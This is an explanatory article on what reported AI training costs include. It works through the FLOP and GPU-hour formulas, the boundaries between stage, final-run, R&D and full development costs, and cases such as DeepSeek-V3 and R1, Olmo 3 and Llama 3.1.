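# What reported AI training costs include, and how the cost of reasoning training compares with pretraining

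## The stages of training and how a cost is calculated

The training cost of a large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, is what a developer spends to make the model, excluding the later expense of running it for users. In most published figures, the money goes on computing, with hundreds or thousands of specialised chips working for days or weeks. Developers have no common rule for what else to include. One may count only the final computation that produced the released model, while another company's accounts combine a whole year of experiments.

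DeepSeek-R1 is probably the best-known case of the resulting confusion. The Chinese company DeepSeek released it in January 2025 as a reasoning model, one that works through a problem in long written steps before it answers. Windows Central's *DeepSeek's $6 million R1 cost-efficient model training might be a ruse* gave $6 million as the reported cost of training it, alongside an outside estimate that DeepSeek had spent $1.6 billion. In September 2025 DeepSeek published its own figure of $294,000, which CTV News reported as what the company spent on training R1 and compared with the much higher figures for American rivals.

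These numbers conflict less than they seem to because they cover different costs. The $294,000 is the cost of teaching an existing model, DeepSeek-V3, to reason. The roughly $6 million is the cost of making DeepSeek-V3 itself, so Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* described the $294,000 as coming on top of it. *DeepSeek Debates* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) estimated that all the company's servers cost $1.6 billion to buy. Those servers also handled research, user traffic and trading for High-Flyer, the hedge fund that founded DeepSeek. Patel and colleagues compared quoting the $6 million to mistaking one line in a bill of materials for the price of the whole product.

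### The stages, in order

Training begins with pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a large body of text. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) is a useful example because it documents every stage of training an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. The larger version of the model has 32 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, and was pretrained on 5.5 trillion tokens. The team then trained it on another 100 billion tokens of higher-quality data with a lot of mathematics and code. They call this phase midtraining, but many developers count it as part of pretraining.

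The next stage is context extension, which lengthens the model's context window, the amount of text it can take in at once. Developers usually keep the window short for most of pretraining because each token is compared with the tokens before it, so long documents need more computation per token. The Olmo team trained with a window of 8,192 tokens and extended it to about 65,000 at the end, which took roughly a day. DeepSeek extended V3's window in two steps, to 32,000 tokens and then to 128,000 (*DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, 2024). These stages together produce the base model, which for Olmo took about 47 of the 56 days between the start of training and the evaluation of the finished reasoning model.

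Post-training is all the training that comes after the base model. It usually starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate chosen example answers. The calculation is much the same as in pretraining but involves far less text. Ettinger and colleagues then added a round of preference tuning, which uses pairs of better and worse answers to the same question.

In reinforcement learning (RL), the model has to produce its own training material. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes an experimental version, R1-Zero, made by applying RL directly to the base model. At each step, the model wrote 16 answers to each of 32 questions. Simple rules scored the answers, for instance by comparing a final result with the known solution or by running code against tests. The training procedure then adjusted the model towards answers that scored better than others to the same question.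 Over 10,400 steps, the model wrote about 5.3 million answers, or rollouts, some of them tens of thousands of tokens long.

*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) calls the sequence of pretraining, SFT and RL the standard pipeline, but real projects repeat stages. For the released R1, DeepSeek returned to the base model, fine-tuned it on a few thousand examples, ran RL, fine-tuned again on about 800,000 examples, and finished with a second round of RL. The cost of R1's "reasoning stage" includes all of these steps, and arguably R1-Zero too.

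The last technique, distillation, is SFT on answers that another model wrote. DeepSeek used the 800,000 examples to fine-tune six smaller, already pretrained models from Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama families. It also distilled reasoning from an early R1-type model into the finished V3. Because DeepSeek built R1 on V3's base model, part of the work behind each model went into the other, and their costs can't be cleanly separated.

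### From parameters to arithmetic

Analysts measure training in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. A short formula gives the amount for pretraining:

Pretraining FLOP ≈ 6 × active parameters × tokens

*TESSERA v2* (2026), a paper on AI models of the Earth's surface, has the clearest derivation of the 6. To make a prediction, the model multiplies each parameter by one number and adds the product to a running sum, which takes two operations per parameter for each token. Training then works backwards from the error in the prediction, using two operations per parameter to carry the error signal back to the previous layer and another two to calculate how the parameter should change. OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), also arrives at 6, by tripling the operations in the prediction step.

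The word "active" matters for mixture-of-experts models, which include most of the models in the cost debate. These models contain many parallel blocks, called experts, and send each token to only a few of them. In DeepSeek-V3, each token passes through one expert that every token uses and 8 chosen from another 256, so only 37 billion of the model's 671 billion parameters are used to process it. The others still take up memory, but including them in the formula would overstate the arithmetic about eighteenfold.

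The formula is an approximation that gives too low a figure, because it leaves out most of the computation for attention, the mechanism that compares tokens with one another. *Compute-Constrained Data Selection* (2024) gives a fuller count for Meta's Llama 2 models, which is 12% above the formula's figure for the smallest model and 20% above it for the largest. Those percentages are for a window of 4,096 tokens, and the gap widens as texts get longer. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the computing behind AI, estimated that attention doubles the computation DeepSeek-V3 needs to generate a token once answers average about 4,000 tokens, though that model's attention design requires unusually many calculations.

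In RL, the model first generates rollouts, which takes at least two operations per active parameter per token, and then trains on them, which takes the usual six. Shen and colleagues count the operations used for generation, while *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) applies only the factor of 6 to each training step. Two papers can therefore give different FLOP totals for the same RL run without either being wrong.

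### From arithmetic to dollars

Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, convert FLOP into money with a second formula:

Cost = FLOP ÷ (peak chip speed × utilisation × 3,600) × price per GPU-hour

A GPU is the type of chip that does most AI training, and a GPU-hour is one GPU running for one hour. The 3,600 converts seconds to hours. Peak speed is the manufacturer's figure for operations per second, and it depends on how precisely the chip stores its numbers. For Nvidia's H800, Denain and Wu use about 1.0 × 10¹⁵ with 16-bit numbers and 1.5 × 10¹⁵ with 8-bit numbers. Utilisation is the share of peak speed that the job achieves. It is below 100% because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from each other.

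As an example of the full calculation, suppose a developer trains a mixture-of-experts model with 100 billion parameters, 10 billion of them active, on 2 trillion tokens.

- The arithmetic is 6 × 10 billion × 2 trillion, or 1.2 × 10²³ FLOP.
- A GPU with a peak of 10¹⁵ operations per second and 30% utilisation gets through 3 × 10¹⁴ per second, which is 1.08 × 10¹⁸ per hour.
- The run therefore needs about 111,000 GPU-hours. A cluster of 1,000 GPUs would finish in a little under five days.
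- At $2 per GPU-hour the bill is about $222,000.

The first line is fairly reliable if the developer has published the model's size and the number of tokens. The other inputs are less certain. Denain and Wu assume a utilisation between 15% and 35% for pretraining and SFT, less for RL, and a price between $1.50 and $3.00. The invented run costs about $143,000 at the favourable ends of those ranges and about $667,000 at the unfavourable ends. An outside estimate of a training run's cost can easily be off by a factor of two because of uncertainty in these two inputs alone.

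When a developer publishes its GPU-hours, an analyst has to assume only the price, but the cost still depends on which hours are counted. Ettinger and colleagues multiplied 56 calendar days by the 1,024 H100 GPUs in their cluster and, at $2 per GPU-hour, reached $2.75 million. That period covers crashes, evaluations and repeated trials, as well as nine and a half days when pretraining used only half the chips. An estimate based on FLOP would leave out all of this time unless the analyst assumed a low enough utilisation.

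### Four boundaries around a cost

Both formulas calculate the cost of a chosen computation. The choice of which computation to include usually affects the result more than the chip price does. Nearly all published figures use one of four boundaries for what to count, and each boundary in the table includes everything in the one above it.

| Boundary | What it counts | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
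| Single stage | One part of the final run, such as RL | What does it cost to add this step to a model one already has? |
| Final run | Every stage behind the released model, including the base model | What would a copy cost someone who knows the recipe? |
| R&D compute | The final run plus experiments, failed runs, synthetic data and unreleased models | What computing bill comes with entering the field? |
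| Full development cost | R&D compute plus staff, data and overheads | What must the company earn back? |

R1's $294,000 is the cost of a single stage, if its reasoning training counts as one stage. Adding the base model brings the final run to about $5.9 million. There is no fixed multiplier for getting from the cost of a final run to the cost of R&D compute. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman et al., 2024) estimates that all the computing behind a model costs 1.2 to 4 times as much as its final run, based on what was known about a few models from 2020 to 2022. Epoch AI later estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on R&D compute in 2024, roughly ten times the cost of the final runs for the models it released. This second ratio is broader in scope because it covers all of a company's R&D compute for a year, including research that led to no model, rather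 than the development of one model.

The division between final-run and R&D costs is not always clear. DeepSeek's figure for R1 includes the computing used to create its fine-tuning examples, whereas Denain and Wu treat synthetic data as part of the exploration outside the final run. Olmo's $2.75 million is a final-run figure that also includes a little R&D compute, because it covers several trial versions of the same fine-tuning stage.

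It is easy to accidentally compare costs that cover different stages of training. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026), a guide for governments considering a model of their own, has a table with a single column for cost. It lists DeepSeek-V3 at $5.576 million and MiniMax-M1, another Chinese model, at $0.53 million. The M1 entry is labeled "RL stage", but a reader who compares only the figures would conclude that M1 cost a tenth as much as V3, when the M1 figure excludes the cost of its base model. The same column gives $2.75 million for Olmo 3.1, but that figure is for the earlier Olmo 3. The 3.1 reasoning model took another 21 days of RL on 224 GPUs, which would add about $226,000 at $2 per GPU-hour.

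The $1.6 billion estimate for DeepSeek fits none of the four rows because it is the purchase price of machines that outlast any one model. A training cost should include only the share of the machines' value that the training used up. Cottier and colleagues estimate that the hardware for OpenAI's GPT-4 cost $800 million to buy, while the share of its value used up by the final run, plus electricity, came to $40 million. The purchase price still matters to a newcomer that cannot rent enough chips, because it must raise the full amount before training starts.

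### Marginal and total cost

A marginal cost is the extra spending that one more step requires, given what already exists. A total cost also includes the earlier spending that the step depends on. The $294,000 for R1 is a marginal cost because DeepSeek already had V3's base model and paid only for what came afterwards. DeepSeek has also put V3's weights (its trained parameters) online, so another company could start from the same place without paying the $6 million. Distillation lowers the marginal cost further, because someone who fine-tunes a Llama model on R1's answers pays for neither Llama's pretraining nor R1's RL. Headlines tend to leave out the starting point, which readers need to know to interpret a marginal cost.

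Denain and Wu point out that if a leading company uses most of its computing on experiments to find out what works, a competitor that learns the answer could reproduce the result for a fraction of the original cost. The leader still has to earn back the whole amount. The competitor would still pay somewhat more than the cost of the final run, because training recipes do not transfer perfectly. Ettinger and colleagues found that they had to run post-training stages several times to find good settings for their base model. This was especially true of RL, because the theory behind it is less developed.

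## What developers report about the cost of a base model

The best-known cost figure for a base model comes from a table in the introduction to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*. DeepSeek counted the GPU-hours for each stage of training and converted them to dollars at an assumed rental price of $2 per GPU-hour. The GPUs were Nvidia H800s, a version of the H100 made for the Chinese market. The last column below converts the hours to time on the full cluster of 2,048 GPUs.

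| Stage | H800 GPU-hours | Cost at $2 an hour | Time on 2,048 GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million | 54 days |
| Context extension | 119,000 | $0.238 million | 2.4 days |
| Post-training | 5,000 | $0.010 million | 2.4 hours |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million | 57 days |

The first two rows cover the base model and total $5.566 million. The other $10,000 went to turning it into the finished V3. The hours are more informative than the dollars, because the $2 hourly rate is an assumption. At the $1.50 to $3.00 that Denain and Wu consider plausible, the same hours would cost between $4.2 million and $8.4 million.

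### Checking the GPU-hours

DeepSeek also published the model's size and the amount of training text, so anyone can check the pretraining row with the formula 6 × active parameters × tokens. With 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens, the formula gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Over 2.664 million GPU-hours, that is 3.4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second from each GPU. Based on Denain and Wu's peak speeds for the H800, utilisation was 34% if all the arithmetic was 16-bit and 23% if it was all 8-bit. V3's training used both.

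In *Insights into DeepSeek-V3*, DeepSeek engineers Zhao, Deng and colleagues (2025) put V3's training at 250 billion operations per token for texts of 4,096 tokens. The formula, which undercounts attention, gives 222 billion. With their count, utilisation rises to 39% or 26%, depending on the precision. Both are achievable, since Ettinger and colleagues measured 41% on the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3, using 16-bit numbers.

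So the hours are about what a well-run cluster would need. But the check only shows that DeepSeek's published numbers are consistent with each other. It would not detect, for example, whether the model had trained on more text than the company reported.

DeepSeek's pretraining figure of 2.664 million GPU-hours is exactly its stated rate of 180,000 GPU-hours per trillion tokens multiplied by 14.8 trillion tokens. The company may have calculated the total from a typical rate instead of adding up the hours that the cluster was in use. If so, the figure leaves out any time the chips spent waiting for repairs or restarts.

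Olmo 3 gives a rough idea of how much time crashes and restarts can add. At the team's measured speed of 1,960 tokens per second per GPU, training on 5.5 trillion tokens should take about 780,000 GPU-hours. Based on calendar time, which includes crashes and restarts, the same stage took about 977,000 GPU-hours, or 25% more. V3 probably lost less time, as DeepSeek reported that training was remarkably stable and that it never had to return to an earlier saved copy of the model. Even adding 25% would bring V3's total to only about $7 million.

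### What the total leaves out

Directly after stating the $5.576 million cost, DeepSeek wrote that the figure covers only V3's official training and excludes "prior research and ablation experiments on architectures, algorithms, or data". In an ablation experiment, developers train a model with and without a component to see whether it helps.

The V3 report describes several such experiments. DeepSeek compared 8-bit with 16-bit training and tested both a new way of balancing work among the model's experts and training the model to predict two tokens at a time. The company had already tried out V3's memory-saving form of attention and its expert design in DeepSeek-V2, an earlier model with 236 billion parameters. V2 was a product, but it also served as a large experiment for V3, and the table includes none of its cost.

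The post-training row is the most misleading, though it is the smallest. At the pretraining speed, 5,000 GPU-hours would process about 28 billion tokens, which is plausible for fine-tuning and a short RL run. Preparing the training examples took much more work, which the table doesn't list and $10,000 is unlikely to cover. For mathematics, programming and logic puzzles, DeepSeek started with answers from an internal R1 model, which were accurate but too long and badly formatted. It then trained a specialist model for each subject, using SFT and hundreds of steps of RL, and selected the specialist's best answers as training examples for V3. For creative writing and simple questions, the older DeepSeek-V2.5 wrote the answers and human annotators checked them.

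DeepSeek tested the effect of these borrowed answers on V2.5 by fine-tuning one copy on ordinary short solutions and another on the specialists' data. The second copy scored 83.2% on MATH-500, a set of competition-style mathematics problems, compared with 74.6% for the first, and its answers were about twice as long on average. V3's results in mathematics are therefore partly due to models whose cost is not included in the $5.576 million.

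The reported cost also leaves out salaries and the expense of collecting and cleaning 14.8 trillion tokens of text. Whether it includes failed runs is less clear. DeepSeek's statement about rollbacks applies to the final run, and any attempts it abandoned earlier would fall under the excluded research.

The $5.576 million figure includes the chips indirectly, because it is based on a rental price, which has to cover the owner's hardware, electricity and profit. Adding the purchase price of 2,048 GPUs would count the hardware twice.

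### How the figure spread in January 2025

DeepSeek published the table in December 2024, and it attracted little attention outside the field until the company released R1 on 20 January 2025. R1 performed about as well as OpenAI's o1 on many reasoning tests, and anyone could download it. Journalists looking for R1's cost found the V3 figure of about $6 million. Some reported it as the cost of training R1, and others as the cost of building DeepSeek's AI in general. On 27 January Nvidia's shares fell by 17%, cutting its market value by almost $600 billion, as investors asked whether AI developers would still need so many chips.

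By then, people were applying V3's figure to R1 and, despite the caveat, treating the cost of computing for one successful run as the whole cost of development. The second mistake matters more for the conclusion investors drew. The cost of a final run reflects the computing needed to train a model with a method that already works. Demand for chips also depends on how much computing companies use to find that method and to run the model for users, and V3's table covers neither. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, objected in an essay that month to comparing the $6 million with the billions that American companies spend.

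V3's cost was usually compared with GPT-4's. Asked at an MIT event in April 2023 whether GPT-4 had cost $100 million to train, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said it had cost more. $100 million is about 18 times V3's $5.576 million, but the two figures may not cover the same expenses, because Altman did not explain what he was counting. Cottier and colleagues estimate that GPT-4's final training run used $40 million of hardware and electricity, so he may have included experiments or salaries, or assumed a higher price for computing. Chips and training methods also improved in the more than a year and a half between the two models, so DeepSeek's own work may not explain the whole difference.

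A weaker form of the comparison later appeared in the academic literature. *Challenges and Applications of Large Language Models* (2025) calls DeepSeek cost-efficient because V3 took 2.788 million GPU-hours, or about $5–6 million, compared with about $100 million for GPT-4o. GPT-4o is a different model from GPT-4, and OpenAI released it more than a year later. The paper also attributes the GPU-hours to V3-0324, an updated version from March 2025. DeepSeek had published that figure three months earlier, so it can't include any training that went into the update.

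### A fairer comparison with Llama 3.1

Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, from July 2024, is a better comparison for V3 because both companies published GPU-hours. Its model card gives 30.84 million hours on H100s, which would cost about $62 million at $2 an hour, or 11 times V3's total. Neither figure includes research or staff costs, but Meta did not divide its hours by training stage.

V3 was cheaper to train than Llama 3.1 405B almost entirely because its design requires far less arithmetic. Llama is a dense model, meaning that it uses all its parameters for every token. Zhao and colleagues put its training at 2,448 billion operations per token, about ten times V3's 250 billion. Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens, only slightly more than V3's 14.8 trillion. Llama's total of 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP works out at 3.4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second for each GPU, the same speed as the basic formula gives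 for V3. DeepSeek's engineers deserve credit for reaching this speed on H800s, which have slower connections between chips.

In DeepSeek's own tests, the finished V3 scored 88.5% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, compared with 88.6% for Llama. On MATH-500, V3 scored 90.2% and Llama 73.8%, although part of that lead presumably came from the R1 data. A roughly tenfold saving for a model of similar quality is a large improvement, but it is much smaller than the gap between $6 million and "billions" that dominated the coverage.

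### Disclosures since V3

Publishing a cost table like V3's did not become standard practice, even at DeepSeek. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the company's report on its next generation of models, has no such table in its introduction and gives neither GPU-hours nor dollars in its pretraining section. It does give model sizes and token counts. DeepSeek trained V4-Pro, which has 1.6 trillion parameters (49 billion active), on 33 trillion tokens, and V4-Flash, which has 284 billion parameters (13 billion active), on 32 trillion.

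The table below uses these numbers and the basic formula to make rough estimates for five models. Where the developer's GPU-hours are not available, the estimate assumes each GPU-hour did as much arithmetic as in V3's pretraining.

| Model | Active parameters | Tokens | FLOP | GPU-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 30.8 million (published) | $62 million |
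| DeepSeek-V3, pretraining | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 2.7 million (published) | $5.3 million |
| Kimi K2 | 32 billion | 15.5 trillion | 3.0 × 10²⁴ | 2.4 million (inferred) | $4.8 million |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 13 billion | 32 trillion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 2.0 million (inferred) | $4.0 million |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 9.7 × 10²⁴ | 7.9 million (inferred) | $16 million |

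The inferred rows could easily be wrong by a factor of two. DeepSeek changed V4's attention and several other parts of the design, and lengthened the training texts in steps from about 4,000 tokens to a million, so V3's training speed may be a poor guide to V4's. The formula also leaves out repeated work. V4's training was less smooth than V3's, and sudden jumps in the model's error made DeepSeek roll back to earlier copies. The engineers found a fix that slowed training by about 20% while active, and set it to switch on only after a jump. They described the overall slowdown as negligible, but did not say how much computing the earlier rollbacks had wasted.

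Even so, the estimates make it unlikely that V4-Pro's final pretraining run cost as much as Llama 3.1's. They also suggest that V4-Flash needed about a quarter less arithmetic than V3. Yet in DeepSeek's internal tests, V4-Flash's base model beat V3.2's, a later model of the same size as V3, on most benchmarks. It is hard to judge progress from the cost of a base model without also knowing how good the model is.

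A price for V4's base models would cover a smaller share of the finished product's cost than V3's did. DeepSeek first trained separate specialist models in areas such as mathematics, coding and instruction following, each with its own SFT and RL. It then trained a single model to reproduce what the specialists had learned. A pretraining estimate excludes the cost of training the specialists, including their RL.

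### The $4.6 million figure for Kimi K2 Thinking

Press reports can supply a cost figure when a company publishes none. Moonshot AI, a Beijing company, released the reasoning model Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025, and CNBC, citing an unnamed source, reported that it had cost $4.6 million to train. When users asked about this figure on Reddit, Moonshot's staff replied that it was not official. They said the training cost was hard to quantify because a major part of it was research and experiments.

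CNBC's report did not explain what the $4.6 million covered. It may be an estimate of the cost of pretraining the Kimi K2 base model, which would have been about $4.8 million at V3's speed and price, as shown in the table. Moonshot had finished that pretraining months before K2 Thinking appeared. If so, the figure would leave out the training that made K2 Thinking a reasoning model. The match could also be a coincidence, because uncertainty in the price per GPU-hour alone could change the $4.8 million estimate by more than the difference between the two figures.

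Either way, the number is not a reliable estimate of what the finished model cost. Moonshot's reply is arguably more useful, because it points to the spending that final-run figures exclude.

### How common cost disclosure is

Islam and Zaman (2026), in *What Carries Forward?*, checked the pretraining documentation for 41 releases from 17 model families against 24 criteria from the Foundation Model Transparency Index, a scorecard that Stanford researchers maintain. All the releases had downloadable weights, which excludes closed models such as OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude. Only two of the 41 met the criterion for reporting the computing used in the final run, and two met the criterion for training time, which requires both calendar time and hardware hours.

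DeepSeek's overall score fell from 6 out of 24 for V2 to 5 for V3, 4 for V3.2 and 3 for V4-Flash. The decline is consistent with the missing cost table, but most of the criteria concern training data, so it is not mainly a measure of cost reporting.

The criteria are also strict. Llama 3.1 failed the computing criterion because Meta published a FLOP total and GPU-hours without explaining how it had measured or estimated them. Olmo 3 lost a computing point that Olmo 2 had earned, even though Ettinger and colleagues published a stage-by-stage calendar of the run. A failing mark therefore often means that the developer published a number without saying exactly what went into it, the same problem that arose in press coverage of V3's figure.

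### A developer that measured its experiments

Ettinger's colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) have done something rarer and measured the work that comes before a final run. Morrison, Na and colleagues (2025), in *Holistically Evaluating the Environmental Impact of Creating Language Models*, were interested in electricity, carbon and water, but their data also bear on cost. They start from a simple relation:

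Cost of a result ∝ E × D × H

Developers usually report the cost of training a model once, which is the cost of processing one example (E) multiplied by the number of examples in the training set (D). They leave out the number of experiments (H). DeepSeek's $5.576 million is one such figure.

Morrison and colleagues studied Ai2's earlier OLMo models, which range from 20 million to 13 billion active parameters. Before the final runs, the team did 813 development runs to choose settings, compare data mixtures and test changes to the training procedure. These runs, including the ones that failed, took 680,000 GPU-hours, or 41% of the 1.65 million GPU-hours the team counted for the whole project. At $2 an hour, they would cost $1.36 million.

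In the study's headline comparison, the development runs used 459 megawatt-hours of electricity and the final runs used 913, so development added about 50%. But the 913 includes six models that Ai2 trained for internal experiments and never released. If those count as research, research used 543 megawatt-hours and the released models used 829, so research added about 66%. The team estimated all of these figures by logging the power use of the GPUs in one server during each run and multiplying by the number of servers. Leaving out the servers' other components makes the totals too low, but it should affect the comparison between research and final runs much less.

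Adding 66% to the cost of V3's final run would give about $9 million. There is no strong reason to think DeepSeek's ratio was the same, and it may well have been higher. DeepSeek was developing 8-bit training at a scale where nobody had publicly shown it to work, and its model was far larger than any in Ai2's study. Ai2 could also spread the cost of its experiments over several released models, while a company that releases only one large model has to count the full cost toward that model.

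Development costs are hard to assign to a single model even when a developer measures them. Ettinger and colleagues worked out the recipe for Olmo 3 on models with 7 billion parameters or fewer, where each experiment costs a fraction of what it would at full size, and then quickly applied it to the 32-billion-parameter version. The $2.75 million for the larger model therefore leaves out most of the research behind it, which was done on the smaller models.

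## How outside analysts and laws count the same training run

Most developers of leading models don't publish the GPU-hours or dollar cost of their training runs, so outsiders must estimate both. Many current estimates go back to work by Cottier and colleagues, who estimated the cost of 41 of the largest training runs from late 2015 to 2023. They used three methods, which can give very different costs for the same run.

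### Three methods

The first method charges a run for the value its hardware lost during the run. Cottier and colleagues start with the price of the chips and add the rest of the server, which typically brings the total to 1.64 times the chip price. They then add 23% for the equipment that links servers into a cluster, because this equipment makes up about 19% of the cluster's price, which is equal to 23% of the price of the servers.

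AI chips lose value mainly because newer ones do more work per dollar. At the rate the team assumed, a chip is worth about 72% of its purchase price after a year. The hardware cost of a run is then roughly:

Amortised cost ≈ value per GPU at the start × GPU-hours ÷ 8,760 × 0.32

In the formula, 8,760 is the number of hours in a year and 0.32 is the annual rate of loss. That rate is a little higher than the actual 28% because the formula treats the decline as a straight line, which makes little difference for a run of a few months. With electricity added, the chips account on average for 44% of the total cost, the rest of the servers for 29%, networking for 17% and energy for 9%.

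This 2024 method leaves out the cost of the data centre that houses the servers. In a May 2026 analysis listed in Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, servers made up 60% of the total cost of owning a one-gigawatt data centre. The method does count networking, which is part of the other 40%, but a company that builds its own data centres still pays for much more than the method includes.

The second method is to multiply the GPU-hours by a cloud rental price. Cloud companies negotiate large discounts on their list prices, so the team used the rate for a three-year commitment as the closest match to what a developer would pay. The resulting estimates are, on average, about twice as high as those from the first method. A rental price covers the cloud company's buildings, staff and profit, and many of the largest developers own their chips or have private deals.

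It is hard to tell whether rental prices or amortised hardware costs give the more accurate estimate, because very few developers have published both how much computing they used and what they paid for it. Meta's logbook for OPT-175B, a 2022 language model, implies a cost of $1.98 million. Cottier and colleagues estimated $1.5 million using rental prices and $0.7 million using amortised hardware costs. For BLOOM, an open model from the same year, they used the project's grant to calculate a cost of about $1.2 million, which lies between their two estimates. They consider the amortised figures accurate to within a factor of three or four for models trained on GPUs.

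For some models even that may be optimistic. The chip type and training time for GPT-4 come from second-hand reports. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, a guide to the group's model database, lists GPT-4 as an example of its lowest confidence class, in which estimates can be off by a factor of 31 in either direction. The $40 million figure for GPT-4's final run is a reasonable central guess, but people often quote it as a measurement.

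The third method covers the whole development of a model, including experiments and staff. Cottier and colleagues applied it to only four models, GPT-3, OPT-175B, GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Ultra. For computing, they multiplied the figure for the final run by 1.2 to 4, with a median of 2.2. For staff, they counted the contributors named in each model's paper and estimated how much of their time the project took. The median assumption was 20% of a full-time job for every model except Gemini Ultra. They put median pay at $330,000 a year, including taxes, benefits and company shares.

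| Share of development cost | Equity included | Equity left out |
|---|---|---|
| R&D staff | 29–49% | 19–33% |
| Computing hardware | 47–64% | 61–76% |
| Energy | 2–6% | 2–7% |

How an estimate treats equity matters because equity is a large and uncertain part of pay at AI companies. The team estimates it at $35,000 to $490,000 per person per year, while base salaries range only from $140,000 to $160,000. Giving shares to employees uses no cash, so an estimate of how much money a company must raise might reasonably leave equity out. It is still a cost to the existing owners, because their stakes shrink.

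The 49% at the top of the staff range is for Gemini Ultra and is probably too high for a typical model. Google makes its own chips, which keeps its hardware cost down, and the Gemini paper lists 941 contributors, compared with 284 for GPT-4. The published ranges vary slightly. One passage of the study gives a staff share of 21–33% without equity, and an Epoch AI summary, *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024), gives 47–67% for hardware.

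### How fast costs are growing

The study's most quoted finding is that the amortised cost of the largest training runs had risen by a factor of 2.4 a year since 2016, with a 90% confidence interval of 2.0 to 2.9. Cottier and colleagues extended that trend from GPT-4's $40 million and expected the first billion-dollar run by the start of 2027.

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* dashboard, updated on 5 November 2026, gives a higher rate, with training costs rising by a factor of 3.5 a year. The dashboard doesn't explain how this number was calculated, but the number is consistent with two others published beside it. Training compute for leading language models has grown by a factor of 5 a year since 2020, and chip performance per dollar has grown by a factor of 1.49 a year since 2023. Dividing the first by the second gives 3.4.

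A separate Epoch AI page still gives the old rate of 2.4 and lists amortised costs up to xAI's Grok 4, at $500 million in July 2025. From GPT-4 to Grok 4, the cost of the most expensive model on that list grew by a factor of about 3 a year, which is between the two rates. Two models are too few to establish a trend, but they suggest that 2.4 is too low for recent years. The two rates may also describe different periods, since the 2024 study goes back to 2016, when even the largest runs were cheap.

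### DeepSeek-V3 at three prices

DeepSeek-V3 is a good test of how much the costing method matters, because DeepSeek published the number of GPU-hours used, 2.788 million. At DeepSeek's assumed rental price of $2 per GPU-hour, the run cost $5.6 million.

The other two methods need a purchase price for the H800, and there is no reliable public one. Heise's *DeepSeek*, a news article, provides a rough substitute. It attributes the estimated $1.6 billion cost of DeepSeek's servers to about 60,000 GPUs, which works out to $26,700 per GPU, including its share of the server. This is an average over four types of chip, so the true figure for an H800 could be well above or below it. Adding 23% for networking gives $32,800.

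- Buying the cluster of 2,048 GPUs at that price would cost $67 million.
- If the chips were a year old when training began, each was worth about $23,800. The run used 318 GPU-years, so the formula gives $2.4 million for the hardware.
- An eight-GPU H100 server draws up to 10.2 kilowatts. Assuming that H800 servers draw the same, run at 75% of that on average and need another quarter for cooling and power distribution, the run used 3.3 million kilowatt-hours. At 10 cents each, the electricity cost $0.3 million.

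| Method | Cost of the V3 run |
|---|---|
| Amortised hardware and energy | $2.8 million |
| Rental at $2 an hour | $5.6 million |
| Purchase of the cluster | $67 million |

The highest figure is 24 times the lowest, although the model, chips and hours are the same in every row. The amortised figure is the most sensitive to the assumptions. Epoch AI puts the amortised cost of Llama 3.1 405B at $50 million, or $1.62 per GPU-hour that Meta reported. At that rate, V3 would cost $4.5 million. Newer or more expensive chips would explain the difference.

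Patel and colleagues report that DeepSeek mostly runs its own data centres. It may therefore have paid less for the final run than the $5.6 million estimated from rental prices. That figure is a better estimate of what the run would cost a company that had to rent.

Applying the third method to V3 would mean guessing the costs of both experiments and staff. The staff shares in the 2024 study are probably a poor guide, because V3's computing was so cheap. Patel and colleagues put DeepSeek's workforce at about 150 people. If each cost the company only $100,000 a year, the annual wage bill would be $15 million, more than five times the amortised cost of the final run. Only part of that bill belongs to V3, because those people also worked on other models, but staff could easily have cost more than the final run's computing.

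### The $1.6 billion estimate for DeepSeek

Patel and his co-authors at SemiAnalysis, a research firm that follows the chip industry, estimate that DeepSeek's servers cost about $1.6 billion to buy and $944 million to operate. Both figures depend on how many chips DeepSeek could use, which the company has not disclosed. The analysts present these figures as their beliefs and refer readers to their firm's Accelerator Model for details.

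According to Heise, the fleet behind the estimate consists of 10,000 A100s from before the American export restrictions, 10,000 H100s from the grey market, 10,000 H800s and 30,000 H20s, a much slower chip that Nvidia designed for China after the rules tightened. The A100 figure is fairly well supported, since High-Flyer bought them openly in 2021. The H20s make up half the total, but some may not have arrived when V3 was trained, since Patel and colleagues describe DeepSeek as having orders for many more. They sound surer of a lower figure, and say they are confident that DeepSeek has spent well over $500 million on hardware over its history.

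The $944 million is harder to interpret because the period it covers is unstated. Under the power assumptions used above for V3, electricity for 60,000 GPUs would cost about $63 million a year. The estimate must therefore cover several years, or many expenses besides electricity, or both.

The main objection to using $1.6 billion as the cost of V3 or R1, which Patel and colleagues raise themselves, is that the fleet also handled High-Flyer's trading and served DeepSeek's users. A fleet of 60,000 GPUs can supply 526 million GPU-hours in a year, and V3's final run used about 0.5% of that.

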